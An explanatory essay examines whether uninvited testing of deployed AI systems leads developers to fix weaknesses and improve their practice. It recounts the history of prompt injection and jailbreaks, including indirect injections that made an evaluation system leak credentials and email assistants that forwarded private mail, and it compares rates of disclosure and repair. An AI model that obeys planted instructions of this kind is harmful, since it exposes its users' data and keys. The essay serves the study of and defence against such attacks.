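# Whether unsolicited external testing of deployed AI systems improves developer safety practice

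## What is unsolicited testing, and what would count as an improvement?

Unsolicited testing is the good-faith probing of a released AI system by people its developer neither hired nor invited. The developer is the company that builds or operates the system, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT or a bank that runs an AI assistant on its website. Testers look for weaknesses, which are reproducible ways in which a system fails to meet its aims for safety, security or accuracy. For example, a chatbot might give the wrong date for an election or help a stranger plan a crime. Testers may report their findings to the developer, publish them, or do both.

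People usually justify unsolicited testing by saying it makes AI products safer. This could mean only that developers fix the problems outsiders show them, or it could mean something much stronger, that developers change how they work. Evidence that they fix reported problems does little to establish whether they also change how they work.

### Who tests, and on whose terms

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) covers 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, as well as audits by journalists, civil society groups, government agencies, law firms and consultancies. Motives vary. Academics usually test to publish, and they rarely accompany their results with demands for change. The newsrooms ProPublica and The Markup investigate on the public's behalf, often after a tip. The American Civil Liberties Union, an advocacy group, often has litigation in mind. Security researchers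 and hobbyists are harder to count, partly because many of their methods for getting around safeguards simply end up on social media (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, *FLARE-AI*, 2026). For its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, covertly tested four of the most used chatbots.

Invited testing is testing by outsiders under an agreement with the developer. It covers contracted red teams (people who attack a system at its owner's request, as OpenAI's external red teamers do), government tests before release, and assessors who work inside the company. The common phrase "third-party audit" blurs the distinction between invited and unsolicited testing. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains that the phrase conventionally includes auditors whom the company itself engages, such as the non-profit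 Business for Social Responsibility, which Facebook engaged to assess its entry into Myanmar. It conventionally excludes journalists and academics who investigate unasked. A finding about "third-party audits" may therefore have nothing to do with unsolicited testing. Birhane and colleagues use a term closer to unsolicited testing, "external auditor", for someone who has no contract with the company under examination.

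A bug bounty falls between solicited and unsolicited testing. The developer publishes rules on what outsiders may test and pays for valid reports, but it does not choose the testers. Any testing outside those rules is unsolicited. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 40% of 264 AI vendors ran a bug bounty.

Attackers are also uninvited and may type exactly what a tester types, but the two differ in purpose and in what they do next. A good-faith tester limits the damage and reports the finding to someone who can act on it, while an attacker exploits it. Developers cannot easily tell them apart from logs, so some offer a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or suspend the accounts of testers who follow stated rules.

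### What an outsider can see

A model is a trained neural network. A product is an application built on a model and offered through a website, an app or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests). Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) stress this distinction in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, and they distinguish both from the wider deployment, which includes monitoring tools, engineers and users. Safeguards, the measures meant to stop harmful use, can be applied at any of these levels. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and they also filter inputs and outputs and suspend accounts. GAO staff had requests refused, answers removed and accounts suspended during their tests.

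When a chatbot declines a request, an outside tester usually cannot tell whether the model or a separate filter blocked it. Wang and colleagues recommend testing each safeguard on its own, since a strong one can hide a weakness in another, but their advice is for testers who control the safeguards. The distinction between model and filter matters for judging repairs. If a developer responds to a report by adding a filter to one product, the underlying model keeps the weakness, and another product built on it may show it. Filters do vary between products. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default to OpenAI models that OpenAI's own API serves without them. Still, a test of the product at least measures the system people actually use.

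Jailbreaks and prompt injection exploit two kinds of weakness that come up constantly. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. For example, if a museum sets up its treasure hunt chatbot never to reveal the hiding place, a visitor who talks the chatbot into revealing it has jailbroken it. In prompt injection, someone plants text in material that the model reads, and the model follows that text instead of its user or operator. If a prankster ends an email with an instruction to mention penguins, the injection works if the recipient's AI assistant then mentions penguins in an inbox summary.

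Developers treat jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the system's restrictions, differently from prompt injection, in which the user is the victim. Piao and colleagues found that prompt injection was in scope in 10 of the 14 vendor policies that took a position on it, while jailbreaks were in scope in only 3 of 11. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent completely. So a person who reports a jailbreak will often be an unsolicited tester even where a bug bounty exists.

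Testers who want to give the developer time to fix a flaw use coordinated disclosure, in which they report the flaw privately and publish it after an agreed period. A student who notices that a transit company's chatbot gives the wrong time for the last train when answering in Portuguese might write to the company, agree on 60 days, and post the finding on day 61. The practice comes from computer security, where it has been used for about thirty years. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed a similar process for flaws in machine-learning models, including flaws that are not security holes.

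### Five levels of outcome

"The company responded" can mean almost anything. It helps to separate five outcomes.

1. *Report acknowledged.* Someone at the developer reads the report and replies. Even this can fail: 36% of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied had no public channel for reports.
2. *Narrow fix.* The reported example stops working, but others of its kind still work.
3. *Repair of the whole class.* Fresh examples of the same weakness stop working too, including ones that the tester never sent in.
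4. *Practice change.* The developer lastingly changes how it tests, staffs, trains, releases or takes in reports.
5. *Less harm to people.* Fewer people get hurt, cheated or misinformed through the product.

These outcomes need not occur in order. A developer can repair a weakness without answering the email, and a new testing team can work for a year without preventing any harm. The outcomes also differ in who can check them. A patient outsider can confirm a narrow fix or a class repair by running more tests. Practice change happens inside the company, where outsiders mostly can't see it. Harm happens in the wider world, where a person refused by one chatbot may turn to another.

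An invented case shows how much the levels can differ. A customer with a nut allergy asks a supermarket chain's cooking assistant about a jar of pesto. The assistant says it contains no nuts, although the label lists cashews. The customer tries again, gets the same answer five times, and writes to the company. A manager replies with thanks, and within a week an engineer adds a rule that makes the assistant quote the label whenever someone asks about that pesto. The customer checks, finds the answer correct, and posts that the company has fixed the problem.

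The fix corrected the assistant's answer only for the pesto. The assistant still gives the wrong answer about the satay sauce on the next shelf, because nobody connected it to the chain's ingredient data. Doing so would have fixed the whole class of errors. Nobody added allergy questions to the tests that the company runs before each release, or decided who should read the next such letter. Half a year later the chain moves to a newer model, an engineer discards the old rules, and the pesto error returns. The customer's report led to an acknowledgement and a narrow fix, but no change in practice.

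### Why the cause is hard to show

Suppose that a weakness does disappear after someone reports it. The report may have had nothing to do with it.

Deployed AI products change all the time, as *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) illustrates. In September 2025, Facchini had four models decide whether to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name and university in an otherwise identical pitch. All four favored founders from elite universities. A year later, two of the models had been retired and a third was no longer available through the access route Facchini had used. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under a dated name meant to denote one fixed version, but its preference for those founders on the same prompts was about four fifths as large as before. If an advocacy group had sent OpenAI the 2025 figures and campaigned over them, the drop would have looked like a success.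 Facchini does not claim that outside pressure caused the drop. The paper suggests a change in how OpenAI delivers the model as an interpretation, not an established cause.

Coincidence can easily be mistaken for influence, because a developer's ordinary updates also remove weaknesses. Suppose these updates would remove a given weakness after 100 days on average, at a constant rate. The chance that it disappears within 30 days of a report that nobody opened is then 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%. A tester who sends twenty such reports can expect to see about five apparent fixes within 30 days.

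Developers also test their own products, so they may have already found a weakness and begun repairing it when an outside tester reports it. Only the developer can confirm this, and developers seldom do. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models. Eight publish release notes, but only two explicitly flag safety-relevant changes in them. None of the seven that also run a consumer chatbot discloses which dated version of the model the chatbot uses. Much of what changes is also outside the model. A company can rewrite a filter, or the standing instructions that precede every conversation, without changing the model's name. Longpre and colleagues note that a flaw in an online service may be impossible to reproduce after a repair, so a tester who kept poor records may be unable to prove that the weakness existed.

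A developer that overhauls its testing after an embarrassing report has little reason to credit the person who wrote it, so some real influence surely goes unrecorded. Birhane and colleagues tried to trace the effects of audits and found impact hard to detect and measure, and often not yet visible when academic work was published. They deliberately counted many kinds of impact, taking their evidence from the audit reports and from news coverage. That is a reasonable way to find possible cases of influence, but it cannot show what the companies would have done without the audits.

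Showing that unsolicited testing caused an improvement requires a comparison, which such testing rarely includes. Testers pick famous products or ones that have just done something alarming. Famous companies face more pressure from customers, regulators and the press. A product tested after an unusually bad month will probably look better the next month whether or not anyone tests it. Once results are public, companies that weren't tested can read them too, so they are no longer an untouched control group.

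### What better evidence would look like

The most practical design is a before-and-after test that includes companies the testers did not publicly name. Suppose a company they did name fails 40 of a fixed set of 100 questions before publication and 15 six months later, an improvement of 25. A similar company that they did not name goes from 38 failures to 26, an improvement of 12. The estimated effect of the public test is the difference, 13 fewer failures per 100 questions. This assumes that both companies would have improved at the same pace without the public test. The estimate is too high if the testers chose the named company during an unusually bad period, and too low if the other company read the findings and fixed its own product.

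If testers publish all 100 questions, a developer can fix those 100 answers and nothing else. Testers can check whether a fix covers the whole class of failures by keeping back a comparable set of questions that no one outside the test team has seen.

Another approach is to match dated reports to dated fixes. A tester who reruns the same check every day, starting well before sending a report, can see whether a weakness that had lasted for months disappeared four days after the developer received the report. One such match would suggest that the report prompted the fix, and dozens would be hard to explain any other way if the delays were much shorter than routine updates would produce. Most of the records needed for this are missing. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that most collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text, although developers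 need the version and access route to fix a weakness. It is technically possible to identify a deployment reliably. Abraham and Bucknall single out the hosting company Replicate, which labels each deployment with a fingerprint computed from its contents, so that a tester can later confirm that it is the same one.

An experiment within a single company would provide even stronger evidence. A team that had found forty minor weaknesses could report a random twenty immediately and the rest three months later, then compare how many from each group had disappeared in the meantime. Routine updates and internal testing would affect both groups alike, but repairs broad enough to fix unreported weaknesses too would make the effect of reporting look smaller. Delaying reports of dangerous weaknesses would be unethical because it would leave users exposed, so the method is limited to the weaknesses that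 matter least.

Research on inspections in older fields shows that careful studies of this sort are feasible. Raji and colleagues review a two-year randomized trial of environmental audits, in which auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the firms they audited. That result is more relevant to which auditors to trust than to whether firms improve. A more closely related study of 205 English hospitals found that patients rated the wards cleaner during inspection periods. An AI developer might likewise improve only while it expects a test, so evidence that its practice has changed has to come from repeat tests, preferably unannounced. Facebook, for example, had said that it would stop discriminating against minority users in job and housing advertisements, and it took repeated audits to reveal that the discrimination was continuing.

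## Do outside testers find weaknesses before attackers do?

Unsolicited testing can prevent an attack only if a tester finds the weakness before the attacker does, or soon enough afterwards to spare later victims. Who finds it first depends on whether "the weakness" means a general type or a particular instance. Suppose a researcher shows that AI assistants will obey instructions hidden in the documents they read. Two years later, a thief is the first to discover that one hotel chain's booking assistant obeys instructions hidden in guest reviews, and uses this to collect card numbers. The chain had two years after the researcher's finding to stop its assistant from acting on text in reviews but didn't do so, so the finding did not protect its guests.

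It therefore helps to ask separately who first found a type of weakness, who first found a specific instance of it, and whether anyone used the time in between. Outside testers have a good record of finding some types first, above all prompt injection. Their record on specific instances is much harder to defend, and a good deal of their head start has gone unused.

The evidence on when testers and attackers learned of a weakness is also lopsided. Testers date their findings because credit depends on the date, while attackers' knowledge becomes public only when someone catches them using it. Suppose a tester reports a weakness on day 0, an attacker discovers it on day 40, and someone first notices an attack on day 200. The tester's recorded lead is 200 days, but the real lead was 40. The recorded lead would be the same if the attacker had known of the weakness a month before the tester. Because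 nobody can observe what attackers privately know, such comparisons tend to make testers look quicker than they were, by an amount no one can calculate. Private reports that never become public have the opposite effect, because they hide cases in which a tester was early.

### Prompt injection

The earliest dated report of prompt injection in this history came from a tester. On May 3, 2022, the AI security company Preamble emailed OpenAI about a weakness in GPT-3, the language model OpenAI was then selling access to. Preamble had found the weakness while using GPT-3 to classify text. OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Preamble sent more examples the next day and ideas for reducing the risk on May 19. It did not publish the report until September.

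On September 11, 2022, Riley Goodside, a Twitter user, showed publicly that a sentence placed in a text for translation could make GPT-3 output something other than the translation. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) named the weakness prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He explained that companies were building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a customer typed and sending GPT-3 the result as one block of text. The model could not reliably distinguish the company's instructions from the customer's text. Willison compared this with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the customer's text to the database separately, and Willison hoped for something similar in language models.

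Goodside's post came 131 days after Preamble's email. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), an article for the security firm NCC Group, gives the same order of events. Goodside's finding looks like an independent rediscovery, though this isn't certain. Preamble's researchers also wrote an academic paper on the weakness, which Willison links to as "very recent", so knowledge of the weakness may have been spreading.

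Strangers began exploiting the weakness within days of Goodside's post. On September 15, four days after that post and 135 days after Preamble's email, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot, built on GPT-3, that replied to anyone who mentioned remote work. AI Incident Database's *Incident 352* gives the same date. Users quickly got the bot to repeat whatever they liked, including a vow to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work, and one user got it to reveal its instructions. These users were pranksters, and the damage was mostly embarrassment, but their attacks helped persuade Preamble to publish, which it says it did on September 22, 142 days after its private report. Commenting the following night on a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2022), Jon Cefalu of Preamble said the company had published because the issue was getting attention and people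 had now used the attack "in the wild".

So a tester probably did find this kind of weakness first, but GPT-3 still had it in September, after 131 days of private notice. OpenAI may have worked on it, though outsiders could see no repair, and it isn't obvious that one was available. Another OpenAI model already took instructions and text as separate inputs, which was roughly what Willison had hoped for, and injection worked there too. Goodside proposed a workaround on September 12, and another user, Brian Mastenbrook, found a way past it. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that separating instructions from data was extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, given how language models were then built. Early notice helps little when nobody knows how to repair the weakness. The companies building on GPT-3 could have limited what their products did with strangers' text, but they had no way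 of knowing they should while the report stayed private. Even publicity didn't stop the recruitment startup from releasing its bot three days after Willison's post.

In these early cases, the person typing the text was talking to the model directly. The next step, which mattered more for crime, was for an attacker to plant the text where a victim's assistant would later read it, such as in a web page or an email. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) called this indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, and described it in February 2023 as "a completely uninvestigated attack vector". They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they had built. Text invisible to a person viewing a page could still steer the Bing assistant reading the same page. The paper also described how criminals might use the technique to steal personal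 data, run scams and spread an injection from one mailbox to the next.

That was about nine months after Preamble's email and five after Goodside's post. The date when criminals caught up is less clear, and much of the firm evidence is from 2026. Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that year that malicious websites carried injected instructions meant to get past AI systems that review advertisements, push a phishing site up search results and trigger unauthorized payments. It considered earlier detections in the wild low in impact by comparison. Google searched for known injection patterns in a store of two to three billion crawled public web pages a month, which excluded social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Indirect Prompt Injection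 in the Wild* that site owners and contributors, as well as adversaries, can embed instructions, so a count of injected pages can include some that are not attacks.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers malicious activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an attack on an AI vendor. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in the vendor's automated evaluation system, which then disclosed its credentials, including the vendor's keys to models from several developers. The criminal used the stolen keys to run further attacks and tried similar techniques against roughly thirty AI companies in about four days.

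This happened between 34 and 42 months after Greshake and colleagues published. Criminals may well have used indirect injection earlier without being caught or attracting as much notice, so the testers' lead was at most that long. Even half that lead would have been generous by the standards of software security. The vendor, a firm further down the supply chain, had evidently not used it, because years after the public warning an automated system that read untrusted material also held valuable keys. As far as anyone knows, the criminal was the first to discover that this particular system could be made to reveal them. Anthropic adds that the attacker never broke into Anthropic's own systems and failed in every attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model.

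### Jailbreaks

Jailbreaks have a different history, because ordinary users often found them first. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that people had been sharing jailbreaks on Reddit and Discord since the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. One Reddit forum devoted to them gained 12,800 members in six months. The paper describes itself as the first systematic study of jailbreaks in circulation, and it appeared in August 2023, most of a year after users began sharing them.

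For this study, the researchers built a collection called JailbreakHub. They gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 in 14 places, including Reddit forums, Discord servers and websites for trading prompts, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' own tags. Three people then independently labeled a sample of 400 prompts and almost always agreed. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, of which 632 posted only one. Another 28 accounts kept refining their jailbreaks for more than 100 days and posted nine each on average.

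It can be hard to tell whether someone who publishes a jailbreak is a tester or an attacker, because a post reveals little about its writer's motives. Some of these users were surely curious, some wanted erotic fiction, and a few may have had a crime in mind. A forum user who posts a working jailbreak in effect reports it to the developer, but also shares it with thousands of strangers at the same time. There is therefore often no period in which only well-meaning people know about a jailbreak, and the benefit of disclosure depends on whether the developer repairs the weakness faster than other people copy it.

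In 2023 the developers were slow to block jailbreaks that were already public. Shen and colleagues tried the jailbreaks on six models, with questions from 13 categories that OpenAI's rules prohibited. Five of the jailbreaks got answers to about 95% of the forbidden questions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, and the oldest of the five had been publicly online for more than 240 days. Against a version of ChatGPT released on November 6, 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks succeeded less than a tenth of the time. But part of this improvement was a narrow fix. When the researchers reworded a tenth of the text in the most effective jailbreaks, their success rate went from 48% back up to 86%.

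The collection shows that jailbreaks spread early and widely, but it is less reliable as a count of distinct weaknesses. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) checked the entries they took from it. After removing duplicates, they kept only about a third as general-purpose jailbreaks, which a user can combine with any request. Many of the others were long role-playing stories that worked for only one purpose. The collection also misses jailbreaks shared in private groups that the researchers never found, where a serious criminal would be more likely to keep a good one.

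To measure how quickly jailbreaks change, Piet and colleagues studied archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. They found 76 distinct jailbreaks between late February and late December 2023, or about one every four days. They dated each jailbreak to the day its votes peaked, so this figure doesn't measure how often new ones were discovered. Shen and colleagues report that the site stopped updating after May 2023, so many of the jailbreaks that seem new later in the year were probably old ones becoming popular.

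Piet and colleagues simulated ten months of traffic, using the votes to estimate which jailbreaks people would have tried each day, and added jailbreaks from JailbreakHub and harmless requests from real users. They trained a jailbreak detector on the first month. Without retraining, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Retraining it every week on its own predictions, with no further human input, cut the misses from about 4% to 0.3% at a setting where it wrongly flagged one harmless request in a thousand. This method works only if each week's attacks are similar enough to the previous week's for the detector to recognize them. So in 2023, at least among single-message, general-purpose jailbreaks, users were mostly producing new examples of kinds that developers had already seen. This conclusion assumes that nobody was tailoring attacks to the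 detector.

Academic researchers were ahead of attackers on one kind of jailbreak, which uses computers to search for inputs that defeat a model's training. When Piet and colleagues tried two methods of this type, the self-training detector caught only 10% and 14% of the attacks that drew harmful answers. They had left such methods out of their main data because attackers seldom used them, since they cost more and take expertise. Few attackers had reason to adopt them while simpler methods still worked.

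### What attackers actually use

If attackers do keep new techniques to themselves, some of these should show up when they are caught. The best evidence is in the threat reports that AI developers publish about misuse of their own models. A report by Anthropic (2025) includes cases such as a romance-scam bot, a shop for stolen card details and services selling synthetic identities, all existing kinds of crime with AI added. In September 2025 the company detected a more ambitious operation, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude for espionage. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), published that November, describes the operation, which Anthropic considered a fundamental shift. An attacker was early here, at least in practical use, and the developer's own monitoring detected it.

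By September 2026, Anthropic was finding that every class of attacker it investigated, down to individuals with a political grudge, worked in the same way. People chose the targets, and AI agents scouted them, broke in and sorted the stolen data. The agents got in by familiar means, such as stolen passwords, phishing and equipment its owners had not updated, and Anthropic concluded that no operation had depended on an entirely novel technique. The company had picked its most notable and novel cases for the report, so new techniques should have appeared there if they were common among the attackers it caught.

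But the same report also describes attackers who found weaknesses first. A hacktivist used Claude to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress and got into at least four sites through it. A group in China ran an automated search for flaws in security products and network equipment, confirmed several previously unknown ones in its own laboratory, and collected more than a dozen further candidates in a single month. I don't think this contradicts the claim about familiar techniques, because these were new instances of kinds of flaw that defenders have understood for years. But a researcher's earlier description of the general type doesn't help a company whose product contains such a flaw.

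Most of this evidence concerns attackers who use AI against ordinary software, rather than attackers who exploit weaknesses in AI systems themselves. The report has less evidence on the second group, but it supports the same conclusion. Apart from the prompt injection cases, attackers often got what they wanted with little ingenuity, and an attacker has no reason to use a rare technique when a common one works. When Claude objected to the political slant of a task, for example, a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic described the task in more neutral terms and carried on. The US Government Accountability Office's testers also relied on common techniques.

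Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a similar conclusion in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post of November 24, 2026. It had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents, but found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. The agents search exhaustively, learn at once from their failures and run cheaply on open models or illegally resold access. They are also noisy, which for now makes them easy to detect. The NCSC had earlier forecast that, up to 2027, AI would improve existing methods more than it created new ones.

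Both sets of reports cover only some of the misuse. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic can observe misuse only of its own models, and that the most capable attackers may choose other models for that reason. Detection also works best on patterns defenders already know, so new techniques are the most likely to go unnoticed. Although the reports are good evidence about ordinary crime, they are therefore weak evidence about the best-resourced spies.

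Attackers have also learned from testers. According to Martin, the NCSC found criminals using software originally designed for authorized security testing. One extortionist in Anthropic's report appeared to collect bug bounty submissions to scout targets, and claimed to have earned bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into. In such cases, the attacker may well have found a weakness because a tester had found it first.

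### How often do two people find the same weakness?

Software security researchers can't see what attackers know, so they have tried to estimate it from rediscovery, which is when independent searchers find the same flaw. If rediscovery is common, an attacker probably already knows about a flaw that a tester has just found, or soon will. If it is rare, a flaw that a tester keeps quiet about may stay unknown to others for years. The three studies usually cited on rediscovery disagree about how common it is.

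In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, Eric Rescorla (2005) examined whether finding and fixing software flaws depletes them. If a program had only a modest number of flaws, fixing them should make new ones harder to find, and the rate of discovery should fall. Rescorla found no clear sign of such a fall in public records of flaws in several operating systems. This suggested that there were so many flaws that two searchers would seldom find the same one. However, Rescorla inferred this rather than measuring how often flaws were rediscovered, and the rate of discovery could also have held steady because more people were searching or their tools had improved.

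In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study from the research institute RAND, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart (2017) examined a private collection of more than 200 exploits (working methods of attack) for flaws that the software's makers didn't know about when the collection's owners found them. They measured how long it took for someone else to discover each flaw and make it public. This took 6.9 years on average, and in a typical year outsiders disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws.

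In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris (2017) instead checked records of more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including the browsers Chrome and Firefox and the phone operating system Android, to see how often more than one person had reported the same flaw. They estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are discovered independently by at least two people within a year, around three times the RAND figure.

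The estimates differ largely because the studies covered different kinds of flaws and counted different events. The RAND collection belonged to skilled professionals who wanted flaws that would last, so it probably leaned towards ones that are hard to find. Browsers and phones attract many bounty hunters, who often use similar tools and look in the same places. The RAND study could count a rediscovery only if the outsider disclosed the flaw, and a bug tracker records a duplicate only if the other finder reports it. Both methods miss attackers who keep a flaw secret, so both can understate how many people know about it.

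There are good reasons to expect people to rediscover a weakness more often when anyone can express it in plain language. Greshake and colleagues note that prompt injection takes less technical skill and costs less than most attacks on machine-learning systems, and requires almost no knowledge of the model. An attacker needs no source code and can try an idea in seconds. Many products are built on a few models, so many people are in effect looking for flaws in the same place. Prompt injection fits this expectation, since Goodside publicly rediscovered it within 131 days. The chance of that happening to a given flaw is about 2% at a constant rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, and between 6% and 8% at 15% to 20% a year. A single case proves little, especially one that is famous partly because of the rediscovery.

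The answer again depends on whether we count individual jailbreaks or kinds of jailbreak. A jailbreak can be phrased in so many ways that two strangers will almost never write the same one, but hundreds may think of the same underlying idea. Forum data can't easily show how often this happens, because people on forums copy and edit each other's work. Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks in their collection by similarity and identified 131 groups, but jailbreaks in the same group may be copies rather than independent discoveries. No study has yet measured how often people independently find the same weakness in AI systems. A good one would need dated private reports from many testers, which developers hold and do not share. For now, the software figures are a reasonable guide to obscure flaws in a particular product, but they are probably too low for simple weaknesses shared by many products.

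The three studies' estimates may now also be too low for ordinary software, because all three predate AI tools that search for flaws. Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says that flaws organizations have tolerated for too long can now be discovered and exploited at a scale once unimaginable (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The maintainers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. When testers and attackers search the same code with similar models, they are more likely to find the same flaws, so a tester who finds one today should expect less time before someone else does.

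## What do developers do with reports they did not ask for?

If testers have only a short lead over attackers, the value of their reports depends largely on how quickly developers act on them. Developers seldom publish the reports they receive, so the best evidence comes from researchers who found the same weakness in several companies' products, told each company and recorded the responses. In three such studies from 2025 and 2026, the responses ranged from a fix within about two months to no reply.

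### From report to repair

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that someone who can watch a person's internet traffic, such as an internet provider or the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, can often tell what that person is discussing with a chatbot, even though the conversation is encrypted. Most chatbots send an answer in small pieces as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text of each piece but adds only a small constant to its length, so the sizes and timing of the packets form a pattern that can reveal the topic.

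McDonald and Bar Or tested what an eavesdropper could learn from the traffic pattern by asking 28 models 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to tell the two apart from the traffic alone. They estimated that if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering, an eavesdropper could identify a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms for 17 of the models.

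McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made repairs in August, Mistral in September, and Microsoft in October for the models it hosts on Azure. Other providers declined, giving various reasons, and several never answered despite repeated follow-ups. McDonald and Bar Or published in November without naming the providers that declined or never answered.

Two circumstances probably helped. McDonald and Bar Or work at Microsoft, whose security response center helped them notify the other companies, so they had better access than most outsiders. Developers could also copy an existing repair. In March 2024, after an earlier study of a similar leak, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare had described a repair that added filler of random length to each piece of a reply. OpenAI and Microsoft did much the same. The filler only partly closes the leak. On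 one model that Microsoft hosts, it lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% would mean perfect detection. McDonald and Bar Or think the attack is probably no longer practical with current techniques, though they are judging their own employer's repair.

It isn't entirely clear how many companies received the report. McDonald and Bar Or say they notified 28 providers, but this may be a slip, since 28 is also the number of models they tested and only 11 companies hosted those models. They also thank Meta, which isn't one of the 11, for its help, so they must have contacted at least 12. Depending on the true number, the four named repairs cover between a seventh and a third of the companies.

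The makers of AI email assistants did less with the reports they received. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026, Wu, Nan and colleagues tested 63 applications that let a model read and manage a user's mail. They hijacked all of them through prompt injection. The attacker needed to know only the victim's email address and succeeded in fewer than two attempts on average. Depending on its permissions, a hijacked assistant could forward private mail to a stranger, send phishing messages or delete emails. The researchers used their own accounts and made-up sensitive emails in the tests on real applications.

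Wu and colleagues reported the problem to the makers of the 63 applications and of four frameworks, which are toolkits that programmers use to build such assistants. All four framework makers acknowledged it, but only 18 of the 63 application makers did. The reports led to 16 CVE identifiers, which are official entries in a public catalog of software flaws. A flaw can be listed before anyone fixes it, and nobody had fixed these by the time the revised paper came out, so Wu and colleagues withheld the identifiers to avoid pointing attackers to products that were still vulnerable.

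OpenAI had no obvious way to repair prompt injection in 2022, but these vendors had something to try. Wu and colleagues built a guard that checks an email's claims against the mail provider's own records before the assistant acts on them. It stopped all 480 trial attacks, of which 353 had succeeded without it, though it may do worse against attacks it wasn't designed for. Vendors could also have the user approve every risky action, but the assistant would then save the user less work, which may be one reason for the vendors' reluctance.

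The third study concerns a jailbreak reported to three of the largest developers. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) describes writing to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on May 20 without getting meaningful feedback. Rivasseau then emailed individual Anthropic researchers at addresses listed on their papers. One answered and promised to pass a detailed report to the right teams. Rivasseau also sent OpenAI a report through its web form on May 20. OpenAI replied within days, took a full transcript and said it had forwarded the findings. Google never replied to two reports sent the same day through Gemini's reporting function.

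These replies poorly predicted what happened next. By June 5 the Gemini model that Rivasseau had tested was giving shorter answers with less harmful detail, although Google had said nothing. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which no longer offered a setting that the jailbreak depended on. Rivasseau had recommended removing this setting and "would like to believe" that the report played a role, but acknowledges that there was already a trend in this direction. Rivasseau records no fix by OpenAI, although it had been the most responsive of the three developers.

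| Study | Weakness | Who received the report | What they did | State at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald and Bar Or | Encrypted traffic reveals the topic of a chat | 28 providers, by the researchers' count | OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft made repairs; others declined or never answered | Partial repairs at the four named companies |
| Wu and colleagues | Prompt injection in email assistants | 67 vendors | 22 acknowledged the problem; 16 CVE identifiers | No repair |
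| Rivasseau | A jailbreak of several leading models | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | OpenAI replied within days, one Anthropic researcher replied, Google did not | Less harmful detail from one Google model; the needed setting gone from Anthropic's newer model |

This table can't establish a general rate of repair, because the researchers chose which weaknesses to report, and papers tend to cover serious ones that affect many companies. A developer that fixes a small flaw within a week will rarely appear in a paper for it, while a researcher ignored by three companies has good reason to say so, which probably makes developers look worse than they are. On the other hand, researchers backed by a university or Microsoft are likely to get more attention than a hobbyist would. The accounts also come from the researchers, who know whether a company replied but not whether its engineers were working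 on the problem, as Google's may have been.

Other cases are similarly mixed. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier group that reported one weakness to the makers of several commercial language systems. The group received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the weakness at the time. More recently, the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in products built on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic for connecting AI assistants to other software. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that fixes existed for the five flaws the firm had publicly identified, but many of those it had reported privately were still unfixed.

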